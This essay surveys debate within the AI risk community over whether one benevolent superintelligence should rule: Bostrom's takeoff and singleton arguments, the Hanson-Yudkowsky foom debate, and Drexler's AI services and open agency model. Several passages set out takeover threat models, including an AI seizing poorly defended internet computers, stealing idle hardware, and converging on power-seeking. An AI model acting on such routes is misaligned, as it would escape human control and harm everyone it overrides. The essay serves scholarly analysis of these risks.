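# Objections to a single benevolent superintelligence from within the AI risk community

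## The goal in dispute: one benevolent superintelligence in charge

Some of the first people to warn that advanced AI could end human life also hoped that AI would protect people from that danger. They reasoned that if a sufficiently capable system could take over the world, a well-designed one might do so first, stop any worse system from following it, and go on keeping people safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known arguments that this could happen and might be the best outcome. Others who take the risk seriously, or have at least spent years arguing about it, reject the goal. Some of them expect no single project to get that far ahead. Others see no need for AI to rule, think that planning to seize control is dangerous in itself, or want power to stay with many people and many systems. The dispute affects whether AI developers now have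 reason to race for the lead or to keep the leading projects close together.

### Terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A system that outdid the best people at physics, programming, negotiation and military planning would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use a stricter definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a machine "smarter than humanity collectively".

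A *sovereign AI* acts on its own authority in pursuit of broad, long-range goals. An AI with the standing task of keeping humanity healthy would be sovereign if it chose for itself what laboratories to build and what research to shut down. A superintelligence need not be sovereign. For example, one that only designs a vaccine on request and then stops is not.

Bostrom's term for the political result is *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a friendly superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom even counted a moral code, provided that its followers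 favour one another and can check on one another, which gives everyone else a reason to join. If the whole world adopted such a code, and it prescribed enough to coordinate people's actions, there would be a singleton without a ruler. An ordinary world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

A singleton also doesn't have to run people's lives. Bostrom imagined a machine that people would hardly notice, because it would enforce a few background conditions and leave them to pursue conflicting aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. All these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, so an argument that the world needs a singleton doesn't by itself show that a machine should be in charge.

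A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chooses. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter on the subject, and participants disagreed about which historical leads had been decisive. Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men twice brought down a large empire. Others objected that European diseases and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. Fox also suggested the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. The reply was that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and might well have survived losing a few cities.

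The most dramatic route to such a lead is *foom*, or a local intelligence explosion, in which one AI project rapidly improves itself from minor to more powerful than the rest of the world. The term is best known from an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week.

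A future is *unipolar* if one actor holds the deciding power and *multipolar* if several or many do. A world under one AI would be unipolar, and so would Bostrom's world republic. In the multipolar future that Hanson recommended in the debate, firms running software copies of human brains compete for profit and depend on trade with one another.

### How one project could take everything

Bostrom set out the argument for a unipolar outcome most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compares the duration of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the time separating the leading project from the next.

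To reason about the takeoff, Bostrom treated the rate at which an AI improves as a fraction: the effort that goes into improving it (its "optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it (its "recalcitrance"). At first human engineers supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than its project and the outside world combined. Suppose that from then on the system does all the work and the difficulty stays at a constant k. If I stands for the system's intelligence, then

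dI/dt = I/k,

and intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom worked through one such case, in which capacity doubles every 18 months while outsiders do the improving. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes less than 18. These numbers illustrate the feedback and forecast nothing; Bostrom conceded that nobody knew how the difficulty would change near the human level, and that a slow takeoff remained possible.

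The book uses Cold War technology races to estimate the gap between competing projects. Across six technologies that both superpowers badly wanted, the gap between the first to succeed and the second ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about 60 months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would almost certainly finish before a rival's began, while one lasting decades would involve many projects at once.

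Bostrom showed that in the intermediate cases, one project can defeat its rivals even when their takeoffs overlap. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader has a six-month head start. The leader reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. In those three months, the leader could disable the competition and make its lead permanent.

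The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom attributed this kind of restraint to constraints on human organisations: they gain less and less from additional resources, dislike large gambles, follow some rules however much they would gain by breaking them, and have members who must fear each other. If sixty conspirators out of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. A unified artificial agent might have none of these constraints. A large enough technical lead would also remove the harm that makes conquest monstrous. Bostrom imagined a power able to disarm every other nation without killing anyone, or to persuade their populations to give up their weapons. He asked what would be wrong with using that ability to replace arms races with a fair, representative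 and effective world government, and it was not clear to him that there would be a cogent objection.

Every step before that last one depends on speed. In the reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional if change was slower. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, thought that a lead could become decisive even without very fast change. Kokotajlo paraphrased sceptics as expecting something like the Industrial Revolution, in which trade and theft spread growth across many projects and coalitions form against the leader.

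### The case against a world of many powers

Bostrom argues that a singleton is likely under certain conditions. Yudkowsky's post "Singletons Rule OK" (30 November 2008) gives reasons for wanting one. He was replying to Hanson, who had complained the day before that talk of winner-take-all technology invites people to treat a new invention as a total war, and that expecting such a war is enough to cause one.

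In posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky replied that "winner-take-all" describes a technology, not anyone's intentions. He compared technologies to terrain. On smooth ground, no one can pull away, even if everyone keeps secrets. On a steep slope, secrecy lets one participant run ahead and sharing prevents it, so he granted that expectations can be self-fulfilling there. At a cliff, a single further discovery gives someone at least the option of taking over, however openly everyone has shared. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged on the slope and AI at the cliffs.

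A superintelligence that could take the universe would not necessarily harm people. An AI indifferent to people would take the universe rather than trade because it would gain more, 1,000 units against 10 by Yudkowsky's figures. Other possible minds with the same option would not kill people, starve them, reprogram them or tell them how to live. Yudkowsky had also tried to remove the need for well-meaning projects to fight over the choice of values, by proposing that a superintelligence do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

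He thought a good singleton was at least conceivable, and he objected more to the alternative: "for me the non-singleton future is the one that is obviously abhorrent". His first complaint was that where many parties can physically attack one another, all of them have to spend heavily on defence and deterrence. This is the least controversial of his three complaints because states already do it. The other two concern the more distant future.

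One concerns space, and it rests on work by Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who send "seeds" from star to star. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star system against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so Hanson assumed that whoever lands first keeps it. The number of new colonies that an old one can expect to found, before allowing for targets that somebody else already holds, is

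G = R / (C × A),

where R is the stock of resources that the colony has built up by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Now suppose that colonists at the very edge of the expansion have G above 1, so that their numbers grow. Some of them could give up a little of that growth for speed, by launching earlier or aiming farther. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until the edge moves at the highest speed that still allows G to equal 1, at which point, of all the seeds a frontier colony sends out, one on average founds another colony. What the colony has gathered goes into launching the rest, and they perish.

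This outcome follows from some variety in what colonists value, a lack of central control, and enough time for selection to work, even if nobody in the model wants it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that how our descendants behave in space depends on how strongly they coordinate. This supplied a premise of the case for a singleton, though Hanson did not draw that conclusion. Yudkowsky adopted Hanson's analysis and vocabulary and called the result "a vision of futility", a universe that could have held happy lives but held mostly contestants for resources.

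Hanson's frontier needs time to form, which is a weak point in his argument. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a reader called Russell observed that a population that keeps doubling needs surprisingly few generations to occupy every star within reach, perhaps too few for much evolution. If so, the first colonists' values could matter more than selection, and the frontier might never have time to form.

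Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is moral. Any world that successfully forbids slavery or child abuse can stop agents from using their computing power in certain ways, and a world of well-armed equals might not be able to. His example was the mind-descendant of a serial killer that keeps a septillion minds captive in a star-powered computer and can hold off every rescuer. Russell thought the obvious answer was for a hundred neighbours to aim their lasers at the computer's owner and demand that it stop. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know about the captives, since nothing about them shows from outside. Russell answered that a healthy society can require an account of what its resources are used for.

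Another reader, Carl, responded to the laser proposal by arguing that a shared moral code with the means to defend itself is already a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Russell replied that in that case we live in one now, and nobody would object to keeping it. This is a difficulty for the whole case, because the more broadly "singleton" is defined, the easier it is to show that a decent future needs one, and the less that conclusion helps anyone decide whether to build an AI to rule.

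Yudkowsky himself concluded that a satisfactory future needed, "if not a singleton", certain stable properties that hold everywhere, enough to prevent the burning of the commons and the torture of captive minds. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, his fallback was that people whose minds had moved onto computers could bind their descendants by setting up a central constitutional operating system, with its master account controlled by majority vote. This is also a singleton, but a political one, and few of the objections to a ruling AI apply to it directly.

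Bostrom's 2005 note adds two benefits. A singleton that existed before a new technology arrived could stop a small group from using it to take nearly everything, and it could steer evolution away from outcomes that no one would choose. Bostrom also acknowledges the risk that, with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket". When a state goes bad, other states may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as an example to its reformers. Under a singleton there would be no other states to do this, and a bad one with good enough surveillance might last forever.

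### Three claims, and who denies them

The dispute involves three positions that people on both sides often treat as one. The *forecast* is that a singleton will probably arise. The *ideal* is that a good one would be the best outcome. The *plan* is that somebody should try to build one.

A person can hold any of these without the others. Bostrom judged the forecast "more likely true than not" partly because of a long historical trend, unrelated to AI, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He added that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so someone might share the forecast and dread it. Yudkowsky has come to oppose the plan, at least for now. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

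A short argument that Hanson stated on Yudkowsky's behalf during the debate ties the claims together. If AI will soon take over the world, if its creators cannot infer its aims from its earlier behaviour, and if no one can prevent all the other attempts, then the only reasonable strategy is to be first with an AI whose aims one really knows. Hanson accepted the inference but could not accept the premises, especially the speed they assumed.

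Hanson's position on the three claims is more mixed than his reputation as the chief opponent suggests. He denies the forecast in the form that matters here, because he expects growth to come from many contributors across the economy. He was undecided on the ideal, and wrote that it was "not obvious that we would not want a singleton" if we could choose the kind. He rejects the plan in the world he expects, where new AIs cannot easily take over and a project that announces such an aim could provoke serious conflict for nothing. Yudkowsky protested that a person writing a computer program has not declared war on anybody. Much of their disagreement is about facts, since Hanson also said that he might well join the coalition given Yudkowsky's assumptions.

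A reader named Chris flatly rejected the ideal in the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*. He preferred contending powers, even with many incidental casualties, to any singleton he could think of, because he thought some tyrant would eventually capture the controls and leave no hope of freedom reviving. Yudkowsky answered the old saying that absolute power corrupts by writing that "Acton is for humans". He argued that corruptibility is a particular human trait that a designer need not build into a machine, but granted that trusting the humans who set the machine up is a harder matter. Another commenter argued that moral uncertainty favours a singleton because it can dissolve itself, while a wave of colonists cannot be called back. This argument assumes that the singleton would be willing to dissolve.

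Hanson may not count as a member of the AI risk community, since he does not accept much of the argument that AI threatens human survival. But he has been answering that argument in detail since 2008, and Yudkowsky's own institute published their debate. The other main objectors accept that the risk is serious but reject the remedy. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, denies the forecast's assumption that superintelligence would arrive as an agent with goals for the whole world. If it arrives as a range of services that people call on, the plan is unnecessary. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objects to the plan itself, especially the idea that one group should use advanced AI for a single drastic act that stops everyone else. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks a lasting takeover by one system is unlikely because the conditions for it are too demanding.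 He is less certain whether a single benevolent superintelligence would be the ideal outcome. A world of many AIs would allow people to learn from a first failure, but competition among the AIs might erode whatever good values they started with.

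## No single project will outgrow the rest of the world

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its risks would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance of a local explosion, or foom, from a single AI written by hand rather than copied from a brain. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

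Hanson doubts that the growth would stay in one place, whereas most people who doubt this scenario, as Yudkowsky noticed, doubt its speed. Hanson expects machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, and guessed that world output might eventually take only a week to a month to double. But he can't see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could grow so much faster than everyone else, when others are also trying to build better software and would have their own AI.

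### Why intelligence has no single place to improve it

When Hanson read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, he complained that it listed factors that make a local explosion more or less likely but gave no argument for expecting one. He starts his own argument by defining intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining many "modules", parts that evolution has honed for particular jobs, and software combines modules too. Because most tasks draw on many modules, two tasks usually share some. People who do well at one will then tend to do well at the other, even if the quality of each module varies independently. So the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests doesn't show that there is one master ability to improve.

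A system that performs or innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To out-innovate the world, a small project must therefore improve thousands of modules faster than everyone else working on the same problems. Hanson thought this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. Bostrom had based his estimates of lead times on those projects. Hanson also pointed out that rival software would share the advantages over brains that Bostrom had listed for digital minds.

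Hanson doubted that a project could avoid all this work by finding a master design. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall architectures make a huge difference. He also doubted that a team could specialise in "learning" or "innovation" in general, because it would have to get better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

He compared the mistake to one that people in the year 1000 might have made about industry. Industry took thousands of inventions, and it works only because thousands of people run it in thousands of places. But if people then had known that something called industry was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal, they might have imagined a blacksmith inventing an industry, forging it, and waving it about in the city square while everyone bowed.

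In 2010 Hanson made the same point about cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York, without its buildings, was worth $28 trillion in 2006. Most of that value comes from how the city is organised, which nobody understands at a deep level. Someone with a powerful theory of cities could design a better one, sell the land for trillions and spend the money improving the theory. Nobody worries about such a "city-ularity", because cities work well by getting a great many details right, and Hanson thinks minds do too. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer can copy a program and test a thousand variants overnight, which no one can do with New York.

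The history of AI since then has weakened this part of Hanson's case. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Developers now train one general network on an enormous body of text, and it learns to translate, program and do mathematics, so a better training method can improve many abilities at once. Hanson was closer to right when he said in the same exchange that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans have already worked out. The networks get this knowledge from their training text, and no single project owns most of that text.

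### Growth through trade and copying

Hanson's other main premise is economic. He argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that people who think about future technology tend to imagine systems with far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies that import almost no material from Earth, or a refrigerator-sized factory that can make any consumer product, including another factory. He suspected the habit comes from our ancestors' life in small tribes, which produced most of what they needed. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, which he doubts anyone will want to give up.

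To Hanson, a "local singularity" seemed another of these dreams. This was a foom that might start from nanotechnology or space colonies as well as from AI. The world economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before industry, and every 15 years over the last century or so, so Hanson was willing to believe that growth might speed up again. But the parts of the economy have grown together, and in the past small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones. Designing smaller computer chips keeps getting harder, for example, and a richer world pays for the extra effort. One group could break away only if progress in its field depended on that field alone, the group could continue that progress at will, and the results were enough to take over everything else. Hanson knew of no such technology.

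A project with a valuable improvement must therefore choose between keeping it secret and selling it. Selling it brings in revenue to pay for the next improvement, but also lets rivals learn from it and build on it.

Yudkowsky thought computers were a counterexample. Sending information costs almost nothing, yet the typical computer of 2008 did its own calculations rather than sending them to specialised machines elsewhere. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the example is weaker now that people send much of their hardest computing to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

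In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson used Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, as a historical test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to a thousand astonished professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that the group had many of the right ideas decades early, but that these didn't make it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

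Some past innovators left everyone else behind. The ancestors of present life seem to have eliminated every trace of any other kind of life, and humans far outstripped the other primates. The first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads. Hanson attributed the difference to how easily others could copy the innovation, since farmers could imitate their neighbours but chimpanzees could not acquire useful human genes. On his account, how far one AI project could pull ahead would depend largely on how much its rivals could learn from it.

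### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate how much copying matters. Suppose a project begins with 0.1% of the world's capability, so everyone else together has 999 times as much. If the rest of the world stands still, the project needs about ten doublings to match it, since ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase. To do this in four weeks, the project must double every 2.8 days. Hanson cites a doubling time of 15 years for the world economy, so the project would be growing roughly 1,950 times as fast. Even if it had a year to catch up, it would have to grow about 150 times as fast.

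Now suppose that improvements leak. Let g be the project's growth rate and s the fraction of that rate that spills over to its rivals. The rivals then grow at a rate of s × g, the project gains on them only at a rate of (1 − s) × g, and the time to parity is

T = ln(999) / ((1 − s) × g).

With no spillover, T is four weeks. If 90% spills over, the project gains on its rivals at a tenth of that rate, and T rises to 40 weeks. At 99%, T is more than seven years. In the 90% case, the project would have doubled 100 times by week 40 and its rivals 90 times, which no physical economy could do. The whole world would have gone through an explosion and reached whatever limits there are long before parity. Heavy spillover thus turns a local explosion into a general one, and Hanson does not object to expecting something of that kind.

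The calculation favours Hanson in two ways. It assumes that rivals can use whatever leaks, and that the project must match the whole world before it can take over, although an advantage only in weapons or in breaking into computers might be enough. The result also depends on the project's starting share of the world's capability, and so on how much the leading developers hold today. A project that starts with a tenth needs little more than three doublings.

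### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's comparisons with tools and economies left out the main novelty, which was that an AI that understood its own design could improve the intelligence doing the improving. Until now, scientists have improved their knowledge and instruments with brains that have stayed much the same. He compared this difference to that between spending a bond's interest, which makes the total return grow linearly, and reinvesting it, which makes the return grow exponentially, as intelligence does in Bostrom's equation. Since human technology already grows roughly exponentially with unchanging brains, he expected that once computers did the research, progress would either be faster still or fizzle out. He thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would have exactly the strength needed for smooth growth in between.

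Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on how many further splittings each splitting atom causes. In Enrico Fermi's first successful chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. For self-improvement, the corresponding number is how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's example of a process below the threshold was a program that speeds up other programs and is run on itself. If it becomes 20% faster, it may use the time saved to find another 4%, then 0.8%, but its total gain will never exceed 25%. He also discussed EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules, and it became champion at a space-war game without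 having played a human before. Then it stopped making progress. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, and he spent years putting common-sense facts into a database called Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible.

This reply challenges Hanson's premise that feedback works nearly as strongly outside a project as inside it. Hanson answered that economies have always been full of things that speed each other up, and that the total usually comes out as steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two such things, and nothing that slows them down, will show growth running to infinity. He also tried to test the idea against history, reasoning that if changes in how thinking works were the main cause of faster growth, the great accelerations should have come from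 inventions such as writing and science. But few early farmers could write, writing did little for farming, and scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without much effect. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to derive predictions of that kind. Hanson's test therefore doesn't count against his argument, but the argument also has no historical support, since no earlier system had redesigned itself to much effect.

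Self-improvement also explains why progress might be fast better than it explains why progress would stay within one project, because every project with a capable AI could use it. Yudkowsky argued that one project's gains would not spill over to the others, because AIs built on different designs can't easily use one another's improvements. If two of them see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and stores what it has learned in a form the other can't readily use. AI programmers in 2008 shared data, but they hardly ever shared what a program had learned from it. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many different forms and then converge on a few standard designs, after which loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. Practice has since moved closer to Hanson's view. Competing laboratories build networks of broadly similar design, and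 many developers start from one that somebody else has trained and published.

Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs traded improvements freely and no single AI left the others behind, the AIs as a group might still leave people behind, because no one could install those improvements in a human brain. Hanson's argument against a local explosion does not address this possibility. He relied instead on a separate argument that AIs would need the same legal institutions as people.

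Hanson also assumed that a small project has to earn the resources it needs to grow. Yudkowsky objected that large resources might be lying unused. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. It might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or sell a service in such demand that the income from half the machines in a huge rented cluster would pay for all of them, leaving the other half free for its own use. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and later improvements would run on far more hardware. Existing computers might also have much more capacity for thought than anyone had learned to use. A processor of the time performed two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times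 a second.

This seems to be his strongest reply, because it doesn't depend on any claim about the nature of intelligence. But rivals would want the idle computers too. If AI is already valuable before one project's system takes off, most of the hardware that would otherwise be idle may be running other people's AI.

Yudkowsky disputed the premise that progress consists of thousands of small improvements. He pointed to insights like calculus, which made a whole range of physics problems easier at once. An AI that understood AI theory might have several such insights in quick succession. Hanson agreed that insights differ greatly in scope, but thought that broad ones were rare. Even twenty of them, each doubling a system's effectiveness and leading straight to the next, would multiply it by only about a million, which he considered "nowhere near enough". The worked example above needs only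 a factor of a thousand, because a large company starts from a much better position than the single program Hanson had in mind, which starts out weaker than one person.

The last reply draws on evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human can. So a modest change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in its abilities, which is evidence against the premise that a much more capable mind needs a correspondingly large stock of new modules. Hanson thinks humans differed mainly in their ability to learn from one another. Once our ancestors could copy well enough for knowledge to build up over generations, a small difference between brains led to a large difference between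 species. On this account, the human advantage came mostly from sharing knowledge within the species, and a solitary AI would not gain a similar advantage simply by having a better brain. But chimpanzees could not join in that sharing and fell behind, so Hanson's account offers no reassurance to AI projects whose rivals have stopped publishing.

### The exception for brain emulation

Hanson allows one way for a project to gain a great deal at once, which is to build the first brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular person's brain. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the project that completes the last step could quickly go from having no product to having an extremely valuable one. It would also move existing abilities from brains into machines rather than build thousands of modules from scratch. In 2008 Hanson thought emulation would probably succeed before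 hand-written AI.

Even so, Hanson expected no takeover. He reasoned that no one would pay a trillion dollars for an attempt with a 1% chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. The first success would draw enormous investment. He couldn't imagine many different methods of emulation, so he thought rivals could copy a successful approach without starting again, and that the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. He thought the leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

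Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, thought that a year would be plenty. When it becomes cheaper to run an emulated engineer than to hire a human one, the leader can turn computers into researchers. Let s be the researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulations, h the amount of hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, given what the project has learned so far. Then

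ds/dt = h × e(s).

If e rises in proportion to s, for instance, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. A government could supply that hardware by handing over the nation's server farms. The copies could all come from a few trusted people, so millions of workers might start with the same aims and keep their work secret.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. When the project uses an emulated researcher itself, it gives up the rent that somebody else would have paid for that researcher's time, so the leader saves nothing by using its own product, and anyone with money can invest in research. His point holds if the leader can rent out emulations without losing control of the design. Shulman doubted that it could, because patents and copyrights might not protect such a valuable secret. He thought a firm that kept the secret for a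 while would earn a much higher return on research than anyone else. If he is right, a profit-seeking firm has a motive to wait and improve its emulations before selling any.

### Later versions of the argument

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of emulations. He described a small team whose AI surpasses the rest of the world at innovation, theft, or some combination of the two within days to months. He said this sounded like the plot of a super-villain comic book, and gave fifteen reasons to think it unlikely. In several of them, he argued that the world may spend too little on research but not vastly too little, that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, and called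 Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

None of the fifteen deals directly with theft. This is a gap, because an AI that was outstanding only at breaking into computers could steal the idle hardware Yudkowsky described without having thousands of better modules. It would have to outdo only the world's defences. One reader complained that Hanson's citations, when looked up, did not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

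Another critic of Hanson argued that getting smarter doesn't require adding or improving modules. Malcolm McLean reorganised world trade with existing ships, trucks and ports by treating a standard metal box as the thing to be moved. An AI might likewise get ahead by asking better questions about existing resources. But the example supports Hanson more than it counts against him, because other shipping lines also adopted the container and most of the gain went to everyone who traded.

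J. Storrs Hall, who has written books on nanotechnology and AI, agreed with Hanson that there would be no local explosion, but thought it shaky to expect emulations and not AI in the coming century. In a comment Muehlhauser published, Hall predicted that AI would simply begin to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in and speed up progress. Aviation had developed this way. Almost no one invested in it before 1910, but by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Hall thought something similar was already happening in AI, and he was much closer to being right than Hanson, who had written in 2014 that software might take centuries to rival human abilities. But the feedback Hall described speeds up a whole field of competing firms, so Hanson could still be right that no single project would outgrow the rest, even if he was badly wrong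 about the date.

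## Superintelligent services in place of a ruling agent

Eric Drexler is closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson in expecting AI to improve rapidly, perhaps explosively. Yudkowsky and Bostrom pictured this improvement coming from a single system that rewrites itself and acts in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead describes it coming from a growing range of services, such as translating a text, designing an aircraft or testing a new way to train a network. Together these services, which he calls *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), could do whatever people might want a superintelligent agent to do for them. People could still build an agent with broad goals of its own, but they would not need to.

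Bostrom's institute at Oxford published the report, which gathers documents that Drexler had shared since December 2016, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Parts of it reply directly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If Drexler is right, people can have the benefits of superintelligence without putting any machine in charge.

### Recursive improvement without a self-improving mind

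The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Drexler accepts that machines could design ever better machines, but he thinks later writers added the assumption that the machine doing the designing would redesign itself and pursue goals in the wider world.

Drexler's argument for dropping that assumption is that if AI will gradually automate and speed up every task people do, this includes the parts of AI research that nobody has yet automated, even the research that makes further automation possible. No step requires a system that changes itself. One program can search for better network designs while others devise training methods, write benchmarks or lay out chips, and none of them has to be good at everything. Drexler pointed to programs from 2017 that had discovered improved network designs and training rules. People still had to define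 what those programs searched through, and he expected that to remain true for some time.

A simplified calculation shows how partial automation adds up. Suppose that research consists of steps that follow one another, and that machines take over a share f of the original working time and do it almost instantly. Research then runs

S = 1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as before. With half of the work automated it goes twice as fast, with 90% ten times, and with 99% a hundred times. Progress thus speeds up long before machines do everything, but the largest gains come when people do very little. The formula leaves out the computing time that experiments need, which could become the main limit.

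Drexler thinks a self-improving agent would be harder to build than a collection of research tools, because it would need all the same abilities and its designers would also have to integrate them tightly and make the whole system act independently. He therefore expects that such an agent, if anyone builds one, will arrive in a world that already has superintelligent services. It would then face defences that other highly capable systems had already helped to prepare, whereas in Bostrom's scenario the first system to complete its takeoff has no equal.

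A single owner could control improvement even if it were spread over many systems. Drexler holds that automated research is compatible with strong centralisation, and that AI could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. A company with the best research services might outgrow its rivals, which Hanson doubts, and its directors would then hold the power. CAIS directly challenges the need for a sovereign AI, but it does much less to rule out a singleton.

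### What keeps a service within bounds

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Developers typically optimise services to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation system, for example, takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. A deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry might improve the translation, but once the system has finished the last sentence, the task gives it no use for more computers and no reason to keep running.

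Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on seeking power, because an agent can usually get more of whatever it wants by staying in existence, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. Drexler agrees when the goal is open-ended and concerns the indefinite future. But he points to another of Bostrom's claims, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a small, finite goal. An AI translator with such a goal would do its job worse if it paused to acquire a data centre, because it would finish late and cost too much.

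Drexler also distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". People call a child intelligent for what it can learn and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. In humans the two are hard to separate, although an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve difficult problems. AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version, which they can test beforehand. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can collect experience from the whole fleet, train a better version centrally and send it to every car, so no car has to rewrite its own program.

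These limits are part of the task a developer specifies, and training might not produce a system that keeps to them. A client can also combine bounded services to pursue a goal that has no such limits. A government, for example, could order thousands of limited tasks that together carry out a conquest. Drexler expects human organisations, and any AI agents that employ such services, to keep seeking power and resources.

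### Building a factory with an open agency

Drexler's early 2023 post *The Open Agency Model* describes how people could use AI for jobs too large for any one service, such as building a factory. In an *open agency*, separate systems propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results, while people choose among the plans.

A company gives several generative models a description of what the factory should make, a budget, rough sketches and perhaps the plans of earlier factories. Each model *proposes* several designs with different sites, layouts and suppliers. The company will discard most of them, as people already do with most of what such models produce. Other models then *criticise* the designs by comparing costs, looking for hazards and pointing out doubtful assumptions. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

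The company's managers read the surviving plans and the criticisms of them, then *choose* one, or change the goal and ask for more plans. Many systems then *act* in small steps. One orders steel, another schedules the cranes, and a third programs the machine tools, each with its own budget and deadline. Other systems *monitor* the work and compare it with the plan. If the ground proves too soft for the foundations, a system that had no part in choosing the site reports this to the managers, who can revise the plan before the next step.

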